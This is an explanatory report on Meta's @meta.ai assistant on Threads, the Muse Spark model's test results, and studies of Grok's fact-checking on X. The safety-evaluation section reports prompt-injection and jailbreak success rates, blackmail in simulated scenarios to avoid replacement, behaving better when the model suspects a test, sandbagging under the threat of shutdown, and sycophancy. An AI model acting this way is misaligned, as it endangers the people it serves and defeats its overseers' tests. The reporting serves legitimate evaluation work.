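Meta had faced a similar complaint sixteen months earlier and answered it differently. In late December 2024, Connor Hayes, who then ran Meta's generative AI products, told the Financial Times that AI characters would join people on its networks. Hayes said the characters would "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do", according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. *Meta wants AI users* (Nover, 2025) describes the controversy that followed as Meta's first major one of the new year.

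People soon complained about AI-generated profiles that Meta already had on Instagram. These had bizarre personas, and one bot said its virtual love "mirrors cult leaders' tactics", according to *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025). Users also found that they could not block the profiles. Meta called this a "bug" and removed the profiles.

When Meta called the inability to block its earlier AI accounts a bug, it accepted that people should be able to block such accounts. In May 2026, when Hayes headed Threads, Meta offered people other controls instead. The @meta.ai account had a profile and posted replies much as other accounts did, but nobody could block it. Meta did not explain why it now accepted what it had previously called a bug.

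Meta's removal of the Instagram profiles, however, is weak evidence of how much the company valued people's ability to block an AI account. 404 Media described the profiles as old, a colossal failure and in many cases already dead, so Meta gave up little by removing them. It had much more to lose with @meta.ai, because it was trying to make its assistant part of everyday conversation on Threads.

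### Bluesky's assistant

Bluesky, a smaller social network that also competes with X, let its users block its AI assistant. Jay Graber, its former chief executive and now its chief innovation officer, announced in 2026 that the company was working on an assistant to help people build custom feeds. By 12 May the assistant had posted only an introduction, and the public could not use it yet. Engadget reported that it had still quickly become the second most blocked account on Bluesky, behind the US vice president, JD Vance, but did not give the number of blocks.

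The assistant had not given any answers, so people on Bluesky were presumably objecting to having an AI account there at all, or making sure they would never have to deal with it. Many of the people who complained on Threads were probably in a similar position, since most lived outside the test countries and could not have tried the chatbot.

Allowing people to block its assistant was less of a risk for Bluesky, because each person uses it to arrange their own feed and one person's block need not affect anyone else. On Threads, if enough authors blocked @meta.ai and Meta applied those blocks to tags under their posts, people would often tag the account and get no answer. That is a reason to limit blocking by authors, but Meta also kept people who only see the replies from blocking the account. Gadget Review also noted that Grok, which people summon in public in a similar way, has no equivalent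 restriction on blocking.

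## Muse Spark, the model that writes the replies

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, five weeks before it began the test on Threads. It badly needed a better model than its last one, Llama 4, which came out in April 2025 and soon had a reputation as "a dud" (Fortune, 2026). Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions companies use to compare models, according to *Life After Llama*. If so, its scores made it look better than it was.

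In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang's team at the new Meta Superintelligence Labs built Muse Spark, code-named Avocado, in nine months, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Meta also stopped releasing the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Meta had let people download the weights of its Llama models, and many developers had built products on them. Muse Spark was the first Meta model with closed weights, according to *Muse Spark* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models.

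The replies on Threads were harder to study because researchers did not have the model's weights, which would have let them put thousands of questions to their own copy. Until July, Meta also did not sell general access through an API, which lets other people's software send questions to a model. For the first eight weeks of the Threads test, most outsiders could therefore examine Muse Spark only through Meta's apps.

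### Modes and tools

Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech, and it writes text. It can also use tools, such as a search engine, and work with what they return. It launched with three modes. Instant, the default in Meta AI's chat, answers after little reasoning. Thinking works through intermediate steps before it answers. Contemplating starts several agents at once, each a separate run of the model. They propose solutions, refine them and combine the results, which Meta says takes about as long as one long chain of reasoning. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* describes this mode as a way to tackle hard problems in science, mathematics and code.

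Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during training. *Life After Llama* reports that the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to do the same work in fewer steps, and then lengthened its reasoning again to improve further. On Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, Muse Spark produced 58 million tokens, or pieces of words, compared with 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Producing fewer tokens makes the model cheaper to run, which matters to Meta because it doesn't charge for the replies.

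Meta has not disclosed which mode answers on Threads. Instant seems most likely, since it is the default elsewhere and people expect quick replies in a fast conversation. If so, many published results may overstate @meta.ai's performance, because testers mostly used Thinking mode.

### Test results in April 2026

The table compares Muse Spark with its rivals at launch. All scores are percentages except the coding index, which is a weighted average of several coding tests.

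| Test | What it asks of a model | Who ran it | Muse Spark | Rivals in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | Interpret charts and figures | Meta | 86.4 | GPT-5.4 82.8; Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2 |
| MMMU Pro | Solve problems with images from many academic subjects | Artificial Analysis | 80.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 expert-level questions, mainly academic | Artificial Analysis | 39.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7; GPT-5.4 41.6 |
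| HealthBench Hard | Answer the difficult part of OpenAI's health test | Meta | 42.8 | GPT-5.4 40.1 |
| Coding Index | Write and repair software | Artificial Analysis | 47 | GPT-5.4 57; Gemini 3.1 Pro 56; Claude Sonnet 4.6 51 |

Muse Spark came first on both tests that Meta ran and on none that Artificial Analysis ran. Meta's figures may still be accurate, since a company chooses which results to promote. Meta had put particular effort into health, enlisting more than 1,000 physicians to help curate the training data, and it admitted that the model was weak at coding. Meta also reported a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model was in Contemplating mode, so the score is a poor guide to how a free chatbot answers a quick question.

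Muse Spark brought Meta close to the leading models in one release. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, compared with 57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier, although it did no extended reasoning.

### Later versions and the open model

Meta then updated the model almost every month. It released version 1.1 on 9 July with its first paid API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. This version could take in about a million tokens at once, four times as many as the original. Version 1.2, released on 5 August, was mainly an update for programmers. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* that Meta trained it together with its coding agent, Muse Code. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September.

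That version brought Meta closest to the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the generally available variant a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 and behind only models from Anthropic, the best of which scored 66. The 61 is not comparable with the 52 from April, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in the index. The original Muse Spark did not get worse, but its score had fallen to 43 by July, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists the model as deprecated, with an estimated score of 31.

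On 12 October Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them Meta's most capable models yet and claims leading results on tasks for personal and professional agents. They did not put Meta back among the leaders overall. Two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the new version of Artificial Analysis's index, and Google was sixth (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

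By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta did better on price, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no rival could beat on both score and cost per task.

Meta had also promised a downloadable model based on Muse Spark. It had not released one by early July, according to Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026). On 3 September the release was still only planned, according to van Weelie's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). LLM Reference's catalogue of AI models, *Muse Models by AI at Meta*, dates Muse Spark Open to October 2026 and lists it with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. That is far too large for a home computer, but a university or a company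 could run it.

Researchers can test Muse Spark Open, but they cannot use it to determine exactly what @meta.ai would write. They would have to guess at Meta's system prompt, its search software and how much of the thread the model reads. They also could not be sure that the open model matches the version on Threads.

### Tests that resemble questions on Threads

None of the five launch tests in the table covers same-day news. A model can do well on charts and graduate-level physics and still repeat a false report of a resignation. The closest launch result is from DeepSearchQA, which tests how well a model finds answers by browsing. Muse Spark scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7%, a difference too small to mean much. Judging a rumour is also harder in one respect than browsing at length for an answer that exists, because the right answer may be that nobody knows yet.

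Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes several tests that come closer to ordinary questions on Threads, though Meta ran them in Thinking mode and without the system prompt it uses in its products. One is SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with checked answers. Muse Spark answered 67.6% of all the questions correctly and 74.3% of those it attempted, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 79.9% of its attempts right, and GPT-5.4 got 49.9%.

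AbstentionBench contains unanswerable questions, which are ambiguous or leave out essential information, and a model should decline all of them. Muse Spark declined 59.1%, the lowest share among four models, though the others declined only 64% to 65%. People often ask such questions on Threads, such as "Why did the mayor flee?" when the mayor is at work, or "who is lying here?" under a quarrel between strangers.

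In another test, Meta asked models about a chart but left out the image. Muse Spark invented an answer 35% of the time instead of pointing out that the chart was missing. This was by far the best result; Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented answers more than 80% of the time. If the system on Threads does not pass on the pictures in a post, Muse Spark could respond to a question about a photo by describing one it never received.

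An answer's confidence is little help in spotting these mistakes. When Meta asked each model to state how sure it was of its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the models were right only 50% to 65% of the time when they reported about 95% confidence. The exam's questions are unusually hard, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller for everyday facts.

### How often Muse Spark guesses

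Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark tests what a model does when it lacks the answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to penalise wrong guesses, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards a model for guessing when it is unsure.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Readers often mistake the rate for the share of all answers that are wrong.

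Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a rate of 73% for the original Muse Spark. The model attempted 95% of the questions and got 45% right. Those figures imply about 40 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

Version 1.1 cut the rate to 38%, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported 28% for the next version. The newer models were better at declining to answer, but they did not know more. Their accuracy fell from 45% to 41% and then to 38%, while the share of questions they attempted fell to 67%. Version 1.2 gave about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, less than half as many as the original, but it also gave seven fewer correct ones. That would be worthwhile on Threads, where mistakes are public. Version 1.3 declined even more often, and its rate fell again.

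The table compares these rates with those Artificial Analysis published for leading models in the autumn. The October figures come from its article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Date of the result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (original) | July 2026, for the April model | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 38% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
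| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |

The original Muse Spark did worse than all the autumn models, but versions 1.1 and 1.2 guessed less readily than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is rough because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or too public, added new ones and corrected others.

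A low rate does not by itself make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines almost every question it can't answer correctly. A high rate can also exaggerate how many mistakes a model makes. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it had fewer left to get wrong. A model that answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 59% of the rest would make about 18 mistakes, roughly as many as Muse Spark 1.2.

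AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, whereas @meta.ai can presumably search. Good search results would prevent many of these errors. But when a search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or reply that it does not know. The difference between 73% and 28% would matter most in those cases.

### Meta's safety evaluation

Meta dated its safety report 28 April, twenty days after it launched the model. Much of the report is about catastrophic risks. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. It then trained the model and built the surrounding software to refuse requests for such help, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". It gave the same rating for cyberattacks and for loss of human control over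 the model, and its own executives made these decisions.

Meta's results on prompt injection are less dramatic but more relevant to Threads. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. On the AgentDojo benchmark, these attacks worked on Muse Spark 11.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also did worst on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Meta called this a baseline for future products, since most of the attacks assumed that the model could use the user's apps, which Meta AI could not yet do. On Threads, however, any stranger can write a reply that the model may read. An attacker there could not make it send an email but might make it post something foolish or offensive under Meta's name.

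People can also try directly to persuade a model to break its rules. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got Muse Spark to break Meta's content policy in 44.6% of attempts. It succeeded in 37.6% of attempts with GPT-5.4, 31.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outside team of human testers found a handful of other ways around the rules, most of which Meta fixed in Meta AI before launch.

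Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is a subtler problem for an account that people call on to settle arguments. In Meta's internal test, the bare model was sycophantic 62.9% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. With Meta's instructions and safeguards, Meta AI in Thinking mode was sycophantic 50.1% of the time, about the same as Claude. If the tendency carries over to Threads, two people on opposite sides of an argument could each get some support from the account by wording their questions differently.

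Meta says it tested whether Meta AI follows its content rules in many languages and that the system met its standards, but its report gives no figures for these tests. This is a serious gap because Meta was about to test the feature in countries where most people post in Spanish, Arabic or Malay.

In tests set in a simulated company, Muse Spark ran an email account and could protect its goals or avoid replacement only by doing harm. It took a harmful action such as blackmail in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The scenarios are deliberately extreme. The result has little bearing on @meta.ai, which only writes replies, but is more relevant to the Muse agent, which can act on people's behalf.

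### When the model recognises a test

Meta also asked Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to examine Muse Spark. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a page that summarises its evaluations, reports in an entry dated 26 May that Muse Spark had "the highest rate of evaluation awareness we have observed to date". The summary gives no percentage. According to Meta, the model's written reasoning often described Apollo's scenarios as "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo, and gave being tested as a reason to behave well.

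This weakens the evidence from such tests. Suppose a tester asks a model to help deceive a customer, and it refuses after identifying the request as a test in its reasoning. The model may be doing what it thinks the tester wants to see, so its refusal does not show what it would do for a real salesman. Apollo Research has warned that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, which could hide dangerous behaviour until after release.

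Meta followed up by using a second model to check Muse Spark's reasoning in Meta's own tests of behaviour. On average, 10.9% of the samples contained some suspicion that it was being tested. The figure was 17.6% for published benchmarks and 1.0% for internal ones, though the summary of the same report gives 19.8% and 2.0%. Muse Spark may have learned about the published benchmarks from its training data, or Meta's internal questions may have looked more like real ones.

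Meta then compared Muse Spark's behaviour with and without such suspicion. It found a significant difference in only 3 of 20 evaluations and concluded that the effect was limited. But two of those three, the tests of unanswerable questions and missing images, are among the most relevant to Threads. When Muse Spark mentioned a possible test in its reasoning, it declined 82% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 57% otherwise, and invented answers about missing images 14% of the time, compared with 32%.

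The lower scores are probably a better guide to Threads, where real people ask the questions and seldom make them look like exams. The difference is small for unanswerable questions, where the model voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of cases and the overall score of 59% is close to the lower score of 57%. Suspicion may not cause the difference, since a question with an obvious trap is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to decline. The harder problem is that Meta could count only the suspicions that appeared in the written reasoning. A model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, in which case even 57% could be too high.

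Meta found almost no suspicion of being tested in the tests of dangerous knowledge it used to decide whether it could release the model. But when Meta told Muse Spark that high scores could lead to restrictions or a shutdown, its scores fell significantly on two of six sets of biology and chemistry questions. The average fall across all six was small, at most about four percentage points. Apollo also found underperformance, but said its results could neither confirm nor rule out that awareness of the test had influenced the model's performance.

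### The version on Threads

It is not known whether @meta.ai still runs the model that Meta launched in April. Artificial Analysis lists versions 1.1 and 1.2 as available through Meta's API, and version 1.3 through the API and Muse Code. Meta's announcement of Muse Wonder mentions the API, Muse Code and the Muse agent, but not Threads. Meta could still have changed the model behind the account, since it can do so without telling anyone. Meta's safety report says that the system behind Meta AI may change often and that the results describe it only around the time of launch.

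The version could make a large difference to readers, because the later models guessed much less on AA-Omniscience. Anyone comparing replies from May with replies from October might be comparing two different models without realising it.

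## How people use Grok on X and how accurate it is

People on X had been tagging Grok for fourteen months when Meta began its test on Threads. On 7 March 2025, heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported that Grok, already free to use on the network, had started answering people who tagged it. Users can also press a button on a post to read Grok's explanation privately in a chat window, according to *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026).

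Grok has become faster since then. A typical answer took 2.7 minutes in the spring of 2025 and 59 seconds by early 2026. But since August 2025, people who don't pay for X have had a lower limit on their use of Grok, and at busy times Grok now replies only to paying subscribers.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered the same service on X slightly earlier. The technology site Kocpc dates the company's Ask Perplexity account to 25 February 2025. People tag the account under a post to ask about the post or the replies. In June 2025 it also began making videos on request, which Grok could not do at the time, according to Dataconomy's *Perplexity's chatbot now generates videos on X for free* (2025).

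"@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent to the chatbot in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, which cites a count of 447,083 posts asking Grok to check other posts.

### What people ask Grok for

Only a minority of people who tag Grok want a fact-check. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 questions and answers by purpose, in many languages and from the feature's first twelve weeks. General requests for information made up 36.6% and requests to verify something 17.8%. Other users wanted Grok to take a side in an argument, make a joke, alter a picture or explain a post.

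Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern in 41,735 English exchanges from August to November 2025. Of these, 51% sought information and 21.7% were fact-check requests. The fact-check requests were more common deep in a thread, where people are more likely to be arguing already, while requests for advice or something creative tended to come at the start.

The largest study, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), found a much lower share. It counted 1,671,841 fact-check requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts. The studies probably differ in what they count as a fact-check.

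The two studies' estimates of how much people use the feature are also hard to reconcile. The figures from Renault and colleagues imply about 22 million interactions over the whole period, whereas Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August alone. Use may have grown quickly. Some of the posts that Mei and colleagues counted may also have included the account's name without asking it anything, in which case their finding that Grok answers only 62% of requests is too low.

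Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the people in their data had tagged Grok only once, and concluded that many people try it but few use it intensively. That conclusion may be too strong, because they collected only a sample of Grok's replies, so someone who tagged it ten times could easily appear in the data only once.

People sometimes ask Grok "is this true?" rhetorically. Someone who writes "@grok is this true?" under a politician's boast, for example, may only want to make the politician look dishonest. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 in which people tagged Grok and used phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". Their language model classified 24.4% of these replies as rhetorical or as containing no question.

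Before the Portuguese election of May 2025, people seem to have called on Grok mostly to attract attention to their side of an argument, to mock or to moralise. Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos (2026) reached this conclusion in *‘Grok, is this true?’* after reading 525 replies to Portuguese parties and their leaders in which people called on Grok. Only 1% of the replies had a positive tone, but the researchers could not determine the tone or purpose of nearly half, so their conclusion is based on the others.

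Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, describe Grok as an arbiter in polarised political debates. They collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025. In one, for example, a person asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok gave one of them "a narrow edge". But much of their evidence is that politics, wars and vaccines are among the most common topics, and someone in a thread about a war may only be asking for a date. The studies that sorted questions by purpose found that ordinary requests for information were more common.

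### How many people see the answers

Few people see a typical reply from Grok. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found that half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. Most wrong answers therefore mislead very few people, but these medians include replies to obscure posts and are a poor guide to how many people see an answer under a post that millions are reading.

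Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human replies in the same thread. They suggest that people treat Grok as a utility that they are happy to question but see little reason to praise.

Some users may welcome the lack of response. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 corrections made through Grok with 50 that people made directly, across five topics, and presents the chatbot as a way to correct falsehoods without being attacked. The sample is small and includes only corrections that received at least one reply. People who tag Grok may also be more polite to begin with than those who correct strangers themselves.

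### Who asks, and whose posts they question

According to *@Grok Is This True?*, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both groups were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used fact-checkers or panels of ordinary people found the same tendency. Grok's ratings are evidence that it doesn't simply side with its users, though they cover only posts that somebody chose to question.

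Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, so if its verdicts are right, the posts people question are not mostly false. Of all the posts it answered about, it gave mixed answers on a fifth and declined to judge about 2%. The share judged true was slightly higher for posts about the economy and science and slightly lower for those about health and religion, but it stayed between 49% and 59% in every subject.

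Community Notes cannot confirm the half of the posts that are true, because X's rules prevent a note from appearing if it says that a post is accurate. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on these posts, but ordinary readers could not see them. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims either. In a fact-check database that Wack and Warren analysed, 8% of verdicts were "true". A person who doubts an accurate post is therefore unlikely to find confirmation on X except from a chatbot.

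Grok also covers far more posts than notes do. Only 3.3% of the posts in the study had a visible note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok about the post.

Grok may be reducing the supply of Community Notes as well. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than predicted. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that tagging Grok under a particular post made a visible note less likely, but this doesn't contradict Zhou and Hou, because contributors could lose interest in the whole system without avoiding particular posts. Zhou and Hou projected the trend from only three months of data, and any other change on X that spring would look like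 an effect of Grok.

### Agreement with fact-checkers and other chatbots

Researchers have no list of correct answers for a million posts, so they compare Grok's answers with something else. Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers and also compared Grok with Perplexity's account. Wack and Warren gave some of the same posts to a Perplexity model that searches the web. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation, examined how Grok handled a video known to be fake.

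| Study | Sample | Languages | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?*, February 2026 version | 100 posts from February to September 2025 | English | Professional fact-checkers | Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%; they agreed with each other 64.0% |
| The same study's September 2026 version, as cited by Wack and Warren | 188 posts | English | Three professional fact-checkers | Grok-3 agreed 57.9% of the time; they agreed with each other 59.3% |
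| *@Grok Is This True?* | Posts that both accounts had rated | English | Grok against Perplexity | Agreed on 52.6%; gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% |
| Wack and Warren | 600 requests from January and February 2026 | English search phrases | Perplexity's search model | Agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones |
| DFRLab | 312 answers about one video, June 2025 | No breakdown for the video | The video was AI-generated | 31% of answers before a Community Note wrongly confirmed it |

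The 54.5% is how often Grok agreed with professionals, not the share of answers it got right. Bobek and colleagues cite it as a reason for caution, but Grok looks better when the figure is compared with the 64% of posts on which two professionals agreed. No chatbot could agree with both of them much more often than that. Many of the posts presumably mix a true fact with a misleading conclusion, and one careful person may call such a post mostly true and another misleading.

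The comparison between Grok and the professionals is therefore more informative than either number alone. In the first version of the study, Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers was almost ten percentage points lower than their agreement with each other. In the revised version, which included more posts, the gap was 1.4 points. On this evidence, the Grok of 2025 agreed with a fact-checker nearly as often as another fact-checker did. Grok did not necessarily make the same kinds of mistakes, however. A chatbot can be wrong because it invented something, whereas two professionals who disagree may both have defensible readings of a post.

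Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its API. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Perhaps the public account used an older model or took less time per answer. People who tag a chatbot may get worse answers than they would expect from tests of the model.

One comparison found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on about half of the posts, and the other found agreement on about four-fifths. Much of the difference probably comes from which posts each study counted. Wack and Warren left out the hard cases, which were the posts where Grok gave a mixed verdict and those that Perplexity could not resolve. They also used later posts and a Perplexity model instead of its public account. Neither figure measures accuracy directly, because two chatbots that find the same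 mistaken article will agree.

The check against Perplexity still indicates that Grok's verdicts reflect something about the posts, because the two chatbots agreed four times out of five. Random verdicts would also split evenly between true and false, but they would match Perplexity's only about half the time.

Readers often have little they can use to check a verdict. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

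### One fake video and 312 answers

In mid-June 2025, after Iran had fired missiles at Israel, a man posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport on X, presented it as real footage of Tel Aviv's airport, and challenged people to check with Grok. The video drew more than 6.8 million views. He tagged Grok himself, and its reply contradicted him. Other people tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times.

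The answers varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fake, and others confirmed the damage and attributed it to a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at the airport in May. Grok also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. In some replies it described the text in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Several things could explain such different replies to nearly the same question. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A search run a minute later may find different articles, and people word their questions differently.

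If 31% of answers wrongly confirm a video and each answer is independent, someone who asks three times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one confirmation. They can then post a screenshot of that answer and leave out the other two. Someone who asks only once has no way of knowing whether another user has just received the opposite answer.

Grok's accuracy in this case depended on the work of volunteers, and its answers improved after they wrote a Community Note. The earliest screenshot of the note that DFRLab found was from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later answers still treated the footage as real.

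Grok described another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, as apparently real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN in support. Those outlets had reported accurately on the fighting, but a report that missiles hit a city is not evidence that a particular video of it is real.

Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently replied that it could not verify this. The rumour was a claim in words, and checking whether anyone has reported a claim is perhaps easier for a model than judging what a video shows.

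DFRLab drew these cases from nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict that Grok published between 12 and 15 June. More than 80% of the posts it collected were in English, about a tenth in Arabic and a small number in Spanish. It did not check a random sample, so the 31% applies to one difficult video, not to Grok's performance in the war as a whole. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises strongly against relying on Grok for a single check of breaking news or war footage, but notes research suggesting that Grok's answers are more often right than wrong over many posts.

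### What an error rate means for 1,000 requests

A chatbot that checks claims can endorse a false claim or deny a true one, and the number of each mistake depends on which claims people ask about and on the chatbot's accuracy. The table uses invented round numbers and assumes that the chatbot always answers "true" or "false" and is equally accurate on true and false claims.

| False claims among 1,000 requests | Accuracy | False claims endorsed | True claims denied | Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong |
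|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 90% | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 900 | 90% | 90 | 10 | about 1% |

In the first row, the chatbot gets a fifth of the claims wrong, endorsing 100 of the 500 false ones and denying 100 of the 500 true ones. In the third row, only 100 claims are false and 900 are true. The chatbot is right 90% of the time, but it rejects 90 true claims along with 90 false ones, so half of its "false" verdicts are mistaken.

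Wack and Warren found an even split, which is closest to the first two rows. But people may question very different claims during a war or an election, and as the mix of claims changes, a chatbot's verdicts become more or less trustworthy even if the model stays the same.

A chatbot may also be more accurate on one kind of claim than the other. If it correctly judges 95% of true claims but only 65% of false ones, then with 500 of each, it denies 25 true claims and endorses 175 false ones. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, as in the first row, but it endorses 75 more false claims.

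Some tests can detect only one of these errors. In January 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots, including Grok, Perplexity and Meta AI, on ten false claims from the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that together they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Because every claim was false, a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly.

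### Whether readers believe the answers

Experiments suggest that many people believe chatbots' fact-checks, which makes these errors matter more. In a preregistered experiment, Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks by chatbots to 1,592 people in the US. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

People don't seem to be put off by fact-checks when they know AI was involved. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three online experiments with 3,978 participants, describing some fact-checks as written by humans and others as made with AI. Participants still became better at telling true claims from false ones when the fact-checks were described as made with AI.

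The chatbot's name can affect how people respond to a fact-check, though. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. They may have been reacting to Grok's owner, Musk, who is one of the best-known partisans in American politics.

AI fact-checks may still influence some readers whom other fact-checks don't. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to discourage Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. Perhaps they saw the AI as less hostile to their side than journalists. If so, a chatbot could lose that advantage once people associate it with a party or an owner.

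An older experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, is less encouraging. It studied how ChatGPT's verdicts affected people's belief in political headlines and their willingness to share them. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, each participant saw 40 headlines, half of them true, with an equal number favouring each US party. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see them, and some saw fact-checks by humans.

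DeVerna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines, but that its verdicts did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people could become less likely to believe it. The model is now several generations old, and its successors probably make this mistake less often. Readers' reaction to such mistakes is more likely to have stayed the same, and it would apply to the 50 or 100 true claims denied in the example above.

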